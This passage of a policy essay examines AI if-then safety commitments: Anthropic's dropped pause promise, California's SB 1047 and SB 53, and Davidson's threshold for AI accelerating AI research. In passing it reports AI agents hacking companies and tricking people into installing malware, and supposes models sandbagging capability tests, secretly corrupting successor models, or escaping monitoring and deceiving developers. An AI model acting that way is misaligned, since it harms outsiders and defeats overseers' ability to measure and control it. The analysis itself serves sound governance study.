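In an analysis published with GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, Williams and Freund say they at first disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option because the escape clause would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They also valued the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover models that the public cannot use.

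They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it would have been costly to Anthropic, whereas a report that admits to a high risk and then defends going ahead would cause much less alarm. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. They noted that version 3.0 no longer mentioned radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyber operations, and didn't explain why.

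They were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If they were right, the company's commitment to pause was never credible. Its policy had always depended on having enough time to build the safeguards before they were needed, and version 3.0 made this visible.

### From April to November 2026

Four smaller revisions followed, none of which restored the promise to pause. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic could still pause when no rule required it, and the policy now states that the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, redefined the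 AI research threshold again, required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report, and lowered the requirement for sharing the complete version from nearly all staff to at least 200.

Anthropic then took two steps that the old policy might have been expected to produce. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company declared that it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This somewhat supports the claim that a company will declare a threshold crossed more readily when the declaration has milder consequences for the company.

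At the end of the month, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, the company had given up its 2023 promise to delay. That promise had covered training, but the halt to general release leaves Anthropic free to train stronger models and use them internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published that month, Amodei (2026) wanted the industry to slow down but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The halt shows that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety. However, an if-then commitment was supposed to let outsiders know beforehand when the company would stop, and the halt does not do that.

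### Continuity, measurement and will

Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 describes models that had clearly approached the thresholds without definitely crossing them, and mentions no model that jumped past the buffer. This is what we would expect to see if progress were continuous, but it is only moderate evidence, because Anthropic never established how wide the buffer was in practice and so might not have recognised a jump across it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its analysis.

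Measurement failed much more clearly, and continuous progress was part of the reason. Models that improve gradually can spend a long time in the range where a test gives no firm answer. A model that went overnight from hopeless to expert at weapons advice would have been very dangerous, but its test results would have been clear. If, to invent an example, a test can place a model only to within a factor of three in effective compute on either side of the threshold, the uncertain range spans a factor of nine. Models take more than 11 months to pass through that range if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and nearly six if it grows a hundredfold. Anthropic spent at least nine months in such a range with biological weapons, from May 2025 until it published version 3.0. Critics who think that if-then commitments need gradual progress are right about the buffer, but gradual progress also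 makes it harder to tell when a commitment's condition has been met.

Anthropic's willingness to act is harder to judge because no test result ever forced it to choose between a long halt and breaking its promise. The company adopted its ASL-3 safeguards on uncertain evidence, when the burden was moderate. It withdrew the promise for the higher levels before any model had reached them, when it could see that the burden would be enormous. This fits Christiano's worry in 2023 that people would fail to respond to a warning, except that here the company decided in advance not to bind itself to respond.

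How much Anthropic had to give up to keep its commitment depended on the speed of progress. If security against state attackers takes four years to build and the threshold is two years away, keeping the promise means halting for two years while competitors carry on, but if the threshold is five years away, no halt is needed. If progress had been slow, Anthropic could have kept its commitment without being more willing to make sacrifices than it was in 2026.

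## California's frontier AI bills and the charge that thresholds assume speculative risks

A company can adopt an if-then commitment without persuading people who doubt that the danger is real, but legislators have to defend their choice of dangers to those people because a law binds them too. California's legislature passed two frontier AI bills by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. The pessimists of 2023 had worried that tests would not reveal the danger in time, whereas most opponents of SB 1047 complained that the state was about to regulate dangers nobody had shown to exist.

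### What the two bills required

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the rules would have applied to any AI model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill defined a "critical harm" as one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
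- harm on the same scale from an AI that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it

Other harms of similar severity counted too, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Some duties depended only on the model's size. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol describing its tests. The if-then rule applied later, when the developer had to assess whether the finished model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The rule would have delayed a company's own use of a risky model as well as its release, but would not have stopped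 training.

SB 53 has the same computing threshold. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control.

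| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who sets the danger threshold | The law, as an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | The developer |
| What happens above it | No release, and almost no use | Whatever the developer's framework requires |
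| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, or 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million |

SB 53 requires a developer to keep whatever if-then commitments it has chosen to make, but the developer can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law allows changes such as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

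The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what legislators gave up to reduce opposition. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed it.

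### The campaign against SB 1047

In one of the best-known attacks on the bill, a commentary in *Fortune*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) objected that developers would be liable when other people misused their models, although nobody can predict every use. She expected the mandatory "kill switch" to devastate open-source software, because people would hesitate to build on a program that someone else could shut down. She thought academic research would suffer too, because it depends on open models. She also called the size threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

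The final text partly addressed this criticism by limiting the shutdown requirement to models the developer still controlled, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that developers would need only reasonable safeguards against a few very serious harms, and that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily. Li's point about misuse is harder to dismiss, because the duty of care extended to versions that other people had modified, and the developer of an open model cannot track what they do with it.

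Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, attacked the choice of dangers more directly. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, written after the veto, Ng (2024) complained that the term "AI safety" had come to mean "speculative risks that have little basis in science". He wanted the state to regulate applications of AI instead of the technology itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also considered fears of catastrophe premature, according to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm a16z and Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, opposed the bill too. They had money at stake, though many of the academics who made the same arguments had much less.

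Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill favoured "hypothetical existential risks" over demonstrable harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She added that developers did not yet have standard tests to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. She therefore urged legislators to set the bill aside for further study.

In a letter that TIME reported, supporters called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because developers would need no licence and would assess the risks themselves.

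### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected mainly to using a model's size as the trigger for regulation. He wrote that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks.

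Senator Scott Wiener's office protested that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. But both criticisms can be true if the bill measures danger poorly, because it can then cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. A fixed computing threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Anthropic uses to illustrate ordinary progress. A level of performance that took 10^26 operations to reach in 2024 would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, well below the threshold.

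A size threshold is more useful for identifying the first model to reach a dangerous ability, which is likely to be one of the largest. This gives governments some warning before smaller models catch up. Under SB 1047, size determined only who had to run the tests, while the ban on release depended on the risk. Someone who accepted Newsom's criticism could therefore support an if-then rule with a better way of choosing who must run the tests.

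Newsom also wanted regulation to follow an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. This approach relies more heavily on gradual progress than an if-then rule does, even though it sounds more cautious about speculation. A government that waits for demonstrated harm needs small harms to come before large ones, whereas an if-then rule needs only a warning from tests. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes an international report on the "evidence dilemma" governments face: early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities leap suddenly.

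### AI as a normal technology

In 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the optimists' case in much more detail in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but in the way earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people and institutions still in control.

They argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on context the model often lacks. In their example, an attacker collects public information about a company's employees, asks a model to write persuasive emails, and uses the replies to steal passwords. The model may receive only a request for an email, which could just as easily come from a marketing department. Making it refuse such requests would frustrate many honest users and barely slow the attacker. Email filters, secure browsers and staff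 training work better. For biological weapons, they argue for putting defences where people buy materials and order DNA.

They call this strategy resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and limit the damage. The alternative is nonproliferation, an attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on open models. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it fails as soon as someone steals a model or trains an equivalent one. It also concentrates power and can deprive defenders of the tools they need to find weaknesses in their own systems.

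They doubt that a neutral compromise is possible for some policies. Releasing open models spreads defensive tools and limits corporate power if AI is a normal technology, but could be disastrous if AI becomes an uncontrollable superintelligence. Banning them would reduce that danger but lose those benefits. A policy halfway between the two might serve neither view. They do accept some "no regret" policies that help on either view, including transparency requirements, incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protections.

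SB 53 contains several of these policies but not SB 1047's proposed ban on risky models. People with very different views of AI can agree on publishing information more easily than on how to respond to it.

### Four separate claims

When opponents say that if-then rules assume speculative risks, they may mean any of these:

1. The harms are improbable.
2. Naming the harms in a law gives them authority they have not earned.
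3. Testing and compliance cost something even if no model crosses a threshold.
4. Capability is the wrong thing to measure.

Supporters usually reply that a conditional rule imposes little burden if its condition is never met. This reply is much stronger against some of these claims than others.

#### Improbable harms

The reply is most convincing when people disagree only about how likely the risks are. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that any model will pose an unreasonable risk should expect that a ban on such models will almost never apply.

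Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk makes conditional rules look attractive. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether it is really zero but might find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. They classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative too, but not nuclear war. The sensible response to a speculative risk is to keep measuring and agree on what to do if the measurements look bad, which is close to an if-then commitment. However, the comparison with YR4 overstates how informative AI testing is, because astronomers can calculate an orbit far more precisely than anyone can measure a dangerous capability.

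By this definition, they do not consider every harm in SB 1047 speculative. They write that the risk of bioweapons is real, but object to treating it as an AI problem. Ng's phrase covered many more harms than this definition does.

Events in 2026 have weakened the claim that cyberattacks and AI acting without permission are improbable risks. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cites reports of AI agents hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Models have also improved sharply on hacking tests. Critics can still point out that a hacked company is far from mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Anthropic's test results on biological weapons are ambiguous and don't strongly support either side.

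#### The authority of a list

Legislators choose which harms to cover before anyone tests a model, so replying that the rules are conditional does not answer the complaint about authority. Sceptics have to accept the official list of harms even if the condition is never met. Ng feared that "science fiction" about superintelligence would help lobbyists pass laws that benefited a few people at everyone else's expense.

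Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars opposed SB 1047 because its justification depended on premises that the bill did not state and that these scholars did not share.

Some of the bill's later history supports the worry that a list of harms can outlast the argument for it. SB 1047 failed, but SB 53 kept its computing threshold and a similar set of harms. Both bills describe the danger as something AI may be able to cause, and neither estimates how likely it is. This is weaker than an official finding that catastrophe is coming, but the bills still specify which dangers companies should study.

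Li and Lofgren made a related complaint, that attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days, so California did not have to choose between addressing catastrophe and present harms. A legal review in Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws about current problems such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

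The 2026 incidents weaken the legitimacy objection where they provide evidence a sceptic can accept, but they do little to answer it for the more distant harms. People can reasonably disagree about how much evidence a state needs before it restricts anyone.

#### Costs before any threshold

The objection about costs is correct. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and an annual audit for large models, whether or not they were dangerous. Defenders of if-then commitments can only reply that these costs are small.

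Complying with SB 1047 would probably have been affordable for the companies that trained the models it covered. If tests, auditors and lawyers had cost a hypothetical $5 million, they would have added 5 percent to the computing cost of a model that only just met the $100 million threshold. A first violation that caused harm could have cost that model's developer up to another $10 million. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

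In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng was more worried about uncertainty than about fees. He criticised an earlier draft that required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms their models might cause, and asked how they could do this when leading researchers did not know. He also feared that a jury might decide years later that safeguards that were normal at the time had been unreasonable. The final bill required a signed statement of compliance but kept the standard of reasonable care.

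SB 1047 would have exempted start-ups that trained cheaper models, but it could still have hurt them indirectly. Many build on open models that larger companies give away, and Lofgren expected those companies to stop releasing them. A cautious company might withhold even a harmless model, so this harm could occur without any threshold being crossed. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody has been able to measure the harm. SB 53 is a poor test because it puts most of its burden on large companies and, according to its findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily.

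#### Capability and defences

The objection to measuring capability is the most damaging to the conditional reply, because the condition may well hold. A simple model of attacks shows why:

successful attacks = attempts × chance that the attacker has the ability × chance that the defences fail

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 attempted attacks a year, attackers have the ability to carry out 1 percent of them, and defences fail half the time. On average, one attack succeeds every ten years. If an AI model raises that 1 percent to 20 percent, two attacks succeed each year. Better defences could bring the rate back to one every ten years, but only if they failed no more than 2.5 percent of the time.

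A capability threshold depends only on the attacker's ability, so a model can cross it without creating much danger if defences are already good enough. The test result is correct, but the developer still has to withhold a model that could have helped hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. An optimist who expects strong defences would therefore expect the rule to block useful models as AI becomes more capable. SB 1047 was arguably better in this respect than many company policies, because its ban depended on "unreasonable risk", which leaves some room to consider defences.

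Supporters of thresholds can answer that defences are slow to build. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan largely concede this. They had argued that AI changes the economy slowly because organisations take time to adopt it, but they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for that adoption. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They also write that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the leading models gains little time.

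Resilience also depends on timing, because defences have to be ready before attackers can use the new ability, and a hospital may need years to replace old software. If AI improves quickly, a strategy based on defences can fail even though it doesn't rely on speculation. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, when teenagers could take down major websites before security improved. Society recovered from those attacks, but that is less reassuring about a weapon that could kill thousands of people the first time someone uses it.

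Their argument about misaligned AI relies more openly on gradual progress. They expect an AI system to prove itself in minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early. The agents that hacked companies in 2026 only partly fit this account. Their failures were visible and far from catastrophic, but people had already given them enough freedom to harm outsiders. The 2026 evidence does not undermine the main point, that capability is only one part of risk, but it makes it harder to assume that defences and caution will keep up.

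### SB 53 in practice and the proposals of 2026

Outsiders can learn little so far about how well SB 53 works. Companies send incident reports and summaries of the risks from their internal models to California's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from the state's public records law. The office does not have to produce annual summaries of incidents until January 2027. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the computing threshold by the same date.

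The narrowed definition of an incident may leave out the kind of event that worried legislators in 2026. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer counts without an injury, but only if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke it, to escape controls or monitoring, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state's figures might therefore omit an agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, which is a serious gap for people who want evidence before regulation.

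Senator Scott Wiener and the sponsors of similar laws in New York and Illinois now want more than transparency. In September 2026 they asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework with independent verification, according to a statement from Wiener's office. Optimists who feared that a modest law would lead to stricter demands can cite this request, though the legislators gave the recent incidents as their reason.

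Optimists disagree about such proposals. Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented from AI companies' call to slow down. Rao (2026) supports pacing in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* because he thinks smoother progress will be faster in the end. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise, arguing that a gradual start does not make AI normal. It still agrees with much of their policy because slowing down could weaken defenders against adversaries.

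Kapoor and Narayanan judge each proposal by how "extraordinary" it is. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not happened, burdens companies for what others do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 1047 would have done the first two. By the same standard, the speed limit in Amodei's proposed law (discussed in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) is much harder to justify than its audits. Kapoor and Narayanan also challenge supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, and mention the US government's failed attempts to restrict encryption. An if-then rule can meet part of that challenge, because it states in advance what would trigger a restriction.

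They have little objection to voluntary testing before release, which they consider a mild intervention that could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. An optimist can therefore accept a short delay for this purpose without believing that catastrophe is likely. But such a delay can end on a fixed date, whether or not the safeguards are ready.

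## Tom Davidson's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

California's bills list dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a developer can set a threshold for each. A threshold for AI research automation is a harder test of the if-then format, because a model that crosses it can leave less time to prepare for all the other dangers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

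The invented company in the first section had a year of lead time and needed 11 months to respond, or 5 if it halted while it built its safeguards. Suppose AI makes software progress three times as fast, where "software" means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power. If software previously accounted for half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, overall progress becomes twice as fast. The company's lead time then shrinks to six months, so it can respond in time only if it halts.

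In March 2025, Tom Davidson, who had earlier modelled AI takeoff, proposed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. He presented it in a rough research note for Forethought, the research group he had joined, titled *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. He was particularly worried about software progress because it is hard to observe. A company that needs more computing power has to wait for new chips or investors, and its rivals can roughly estimate how much computing power it has. If software alone could drive very fast progress, companies could no longer rule out that a competitor was racing ahead, and might rush as a result.

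### Three times the 2020–23 pace

Davidson sets the danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would halve every 4 months at the threshold, falling to an eighth in a year. Davidson compares this to making the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year, without extra training computation and starting from AI that is already extremely capable.

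He expects that a threefold speed-up would require AI that can do more than 75 percent of the tasks in AI research, and that progress might become much faster soon afterwards. The exact threshold is a judgement. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published the same month, suggests a similar commitment and gives five times the recent pace as an example.

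Unlike a threshold for weapons advice, this one measures a model's effect on the company that uses it. The same model might triple the pace of research at a company with plenty of computing power for experiments but add little at a company without it. A company can observe the speed-up directly only after its staff have begun to use the model, when the danger may already have started. Davidson therefore proposes two warning signs that should appear earlier.

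### Two warning signs

The first sign is that the company has made three years of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, plausibly because of AI. A company that used to halve its training requirements every year would have to cut them to an eighth in 18 months. The company should measure its progress every two months and count gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning as well as from training algorithms. Davidson chose a long period so that a brief run of luck would be less likely to cause a false alarm.

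To find out whether AI is the cause, the company can survey its staff and run randomised trials in which some of them work without the new model. It should pause at least temporarily while it investigates. If AI is highly likely to be the cause, luck is less of a concern, and Davidson would accept a shorter measure of one year's progress in six months.

He says that the first sign will fail if acceleration is sudden, because there will be little time between a doubling of the pace and a tripling. For the second sign, which covers that case, the company tests whether a model can do AI research tasks on its own with the best available tools. In his example of ten tasks, the company argues that a model unable to do five of them will not speed up progress significantly, even if it makes research 50 percent faster. The test does not have to measure the speed-up, as long as it is hard to believe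 that a model could fail and still triple the pace.

That requirement is demanding because a model might fail most of the ten tasks but be excellent at choosing which experiments to run, saving researchers months of wasted work. A misaligned model could also fail the tasks on purpose. The second sign does not rely on gradual acceleration, but it relies more heavily on tests that reveal what a model can do.

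The test can also give false alarms. If a model passes but the company doubts that the model would speed up research much, Davidson suggests a pause while a few employees try it in a controlled trial. A company that then goes ahead should reconsider its decision every month for six months and prepare a harder test that would trigger another pause.

### How an average delays the warning

An 18-month average includes the slower months at the start of the period, so while the pace is rising, the current pace is always higher than the average. Davidson's note does not calculate how much higher. Suppose the pace doubles every *T* months and the company averages it over *W* months. When the average reaches twice the 2020–23 level,

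current pace = 2 × (*W* ÷ *T*) × ln 2 ÷ (1 − 2^(−*W*/*T*))

The table gives results as multiples of the 2020–23 pace. The "two months later" columns cover the worst case, in which the company measures its progress just before the average reaches 2x and has to wait for the next measurement. The 18-month figures in the bottom row also account for the steady pace before the rise began.

| Pace doubles every | Pace when 18-month average reaches 2x | Two months later | Pace when 6-month average reaches 2x | Two months later |
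|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.6x | 2.7x | 2.2x | 2.3x |
| 12 months | 3.2x | 3.6x | 2.4x | 2.7x |
| 6 months | 4.6x | 5.8x | 2.8x | 3.5x |

If the pace doubles every 12 months, the 18-month sign appears about eight months after the pace has doubled and about a month after it has passed the danger threshold. The sign comes too late if the pace doubles in less than about 14 months. The six-month version comes in time until the doubling time falls to a little under five months, ignoring the wait between measurements.

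The pace rises smoothly in every row, so the first sign depends on acceleration being slow as well as continuous. This assumption is stronger than the gradualism most if-then commitments require.

The company could respond by lowering the trigger. With a 12-month doubling, an 18-month average of 1.5x corresponds to a current pace of about 2.4x, much the same as with the six-month version. But a lucky period could reach 1.5x more easily, and people who doubt that AI speeds up research much would have to accept more unnecessary pauses. The six-month version, by contrast, can be used only with strong evidence that AI is causing the speedup, so the company's trials and surveys must already be running.

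### What has to be ready

On seeing either sign, the company should pause development unless it already has strong protective measures. Forethought's note gives priority to three:

- security that can stop a well-resourced state, and the company's own best models, from stealing the weights
- alignment, restrictions and monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned model from secretly corrupting the models it helps to build
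- a responsible outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI rapidly

Davidson gives lower priority to limiting how fast the company advances (a forerunner of proposals made in 2026), adopting a governance structure that can put the public interest before shareholders' interests, and improving forecasts of software progress. He also suggests that the company's internal AI workers use, for example, twice as much computing power on alignment as on making AI more capable. He is least sure about this measure, partly because the two kinds of work are hard to separate.

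If the pace doubles every 12 months, it rises from 2x to 3x in seven months. These measures would take much longer than that to build. Karnofsky judged at Anthropic that security against states could alone take years, so a company that starts this work when it sees the first sign will have to pause for a long time. Davidson's proposal therefore depends on a promise to pause, the kind of promise that Anthropic dropped in 2026.

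### When acceleration sustains itself

The self-improvement feedback loop determines how quickly the pace rises from 2x to 3x. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate both effects with a simplified company where one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers.

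In the first case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, so the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. In the second case, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, so the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. If this continued without limit, the company would complete infinitely many doublings within eight months. Physical limits would stop it first, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

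The quantity that separates the two cases is the return to software research, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. In the simplest version of the model,

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last and the acceleration sustains itself. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. The model contains no sudden jumps in ability, so someone can accept Christiano's view that progress is continuous and still expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

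Estimates of *r* come from comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's best guess, allowing for a fixed supply of computing power, is 0.5 to 2. They give a 30–60 percent chance of a software-driven explosion, assuming that AI fully automates research, computing power stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

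AI progress could pass Davidson's threshold even if it eventually fizzles out. If software doubles in one month when AI first automates research and *r* is 0.7, it improves about thirtyfold in a year before slowing down. Someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion therefore still has a reason to want a threshold.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add the speed-up at the moment of full automation, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–24, with a median of 8. They give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. They have little confidence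 in the exact figures.

The median speed-up from full automation, 8x, is well past Davidson's 3x threshold, so any warning has to come while AI is doing only part of the research. In one version of their model, the speed-up starts at 10 percent and grows in a straight line over five years. The rise from 2x to 3x takes about nine months if the speed-up ends at 8x, and about two months if it ends at 32x. These intervals are simple calculations from the model's assumptions and leave out the extra acceleration from the loop itself, so the real intervals would probably be shorter if *r* were above 1. In the 32x case, a company that measured its progress every two months might find a pace below 2x in one measurement and above 3x in the next.

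A more recent review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), has a similar implication. It uses central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held up progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

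Chan and colleagues' figures imply that the pace of progress would double in nine to ten months and reach triple the starting pace only about three months later. Davidson's 18-month sign would appear when progress was about six times as fast as at the start. His six-month version would appear at about 2.8 times the starting pace, roughly two weeks before the danger threshold. Chan and colleagues do not make this comparison, and they stress that the true value of *r* is very uncertain, with a range of 0.4 to 2.7 for one of the three areas.

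### Computing power as a brake

The best-known objection to an intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments need computing power. A million AI researchers might produce a million good ideas and then wait for the same computers. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines a version of this objection that the research group Epoch had made using a standard formula from economics. If computing power stays fixed and the amount of research labour becomes *L* times what it is today,

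pace = (½ + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*ρ* describes how well cognitive labour can replace computing power. At zero, extra labour always speeds up research, though by less and less. Below zero, research has a maximum pace, however much labour is added. The table gives that maximum and the labour needed to reach Davidson's two speeds, both calculated from the formula.

| *ρ* | Maximum pace | Labour needed for 2x | Labour needed for 3x |
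|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No maximum | 4 times today's | 9 times |
| −0.2 | 32x | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| −0.4 | 6x | 5 times | 22 times |
| −1 | 2x | Impossible | Impossible |

Epoch's example value for *ρ*, from American manufacturing, was −0.4. A maximum speedup of 6x would rule out the most extreme scenarios, but it would not keep a company below Davidson's 3x threshold. Limited computing power alone would do so only if *ρ* were below about −0.63.

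A moderate bottleneck would also make the first warning sign more useful. At −0.4, a company needs about four times as much labour to go from 2x to 3x, compared with a little over twice as much without a bottleneck. If labour grows at the same rate in both cases, the bottleneck gives the company more time between the warning and the danger. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion therefore have more reason than believers to expect the trigger to work in time, though less reason to think it matters.

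Davidson doubts that the manufacturing figure applies. Economists have usually measured *ρ* where the ratio of labour to equipment changes by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Their estimates also cover adding more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same computers.

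Sceptics can reply that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest models are informative, and that the number of these does not grow. Davidson answers that the number the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of computing power, yet algorithms have kept improving. He thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so bottlenecks would have little effect until late in an intelligence explosion. Even so, he gives only a 10–40 percent chance that software improvements alone would increase effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

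The available data do not settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, staff and computing power substitute easily for each other. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, adding staff was almost useless without more experiments. They had only 27 data points, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If their second model is right, even an enormous number of AI researchers would barely change the pace, and the 3x threshold might never matter.

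### The time it takes to go round the loop

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, but companies train AI one model at a time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that when improvement comes in separate steps, progress can approach infinity by a particular date only if the time needed to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. He considers that highly unlikely. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't approach infinity by a particular date, however large each improvement is.

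Training causes delay, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson think a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 percent, they would fit into eight months. They concede that a company might not be able to keep shortening its runs while improving its models fast enough to sustain the acceleration.

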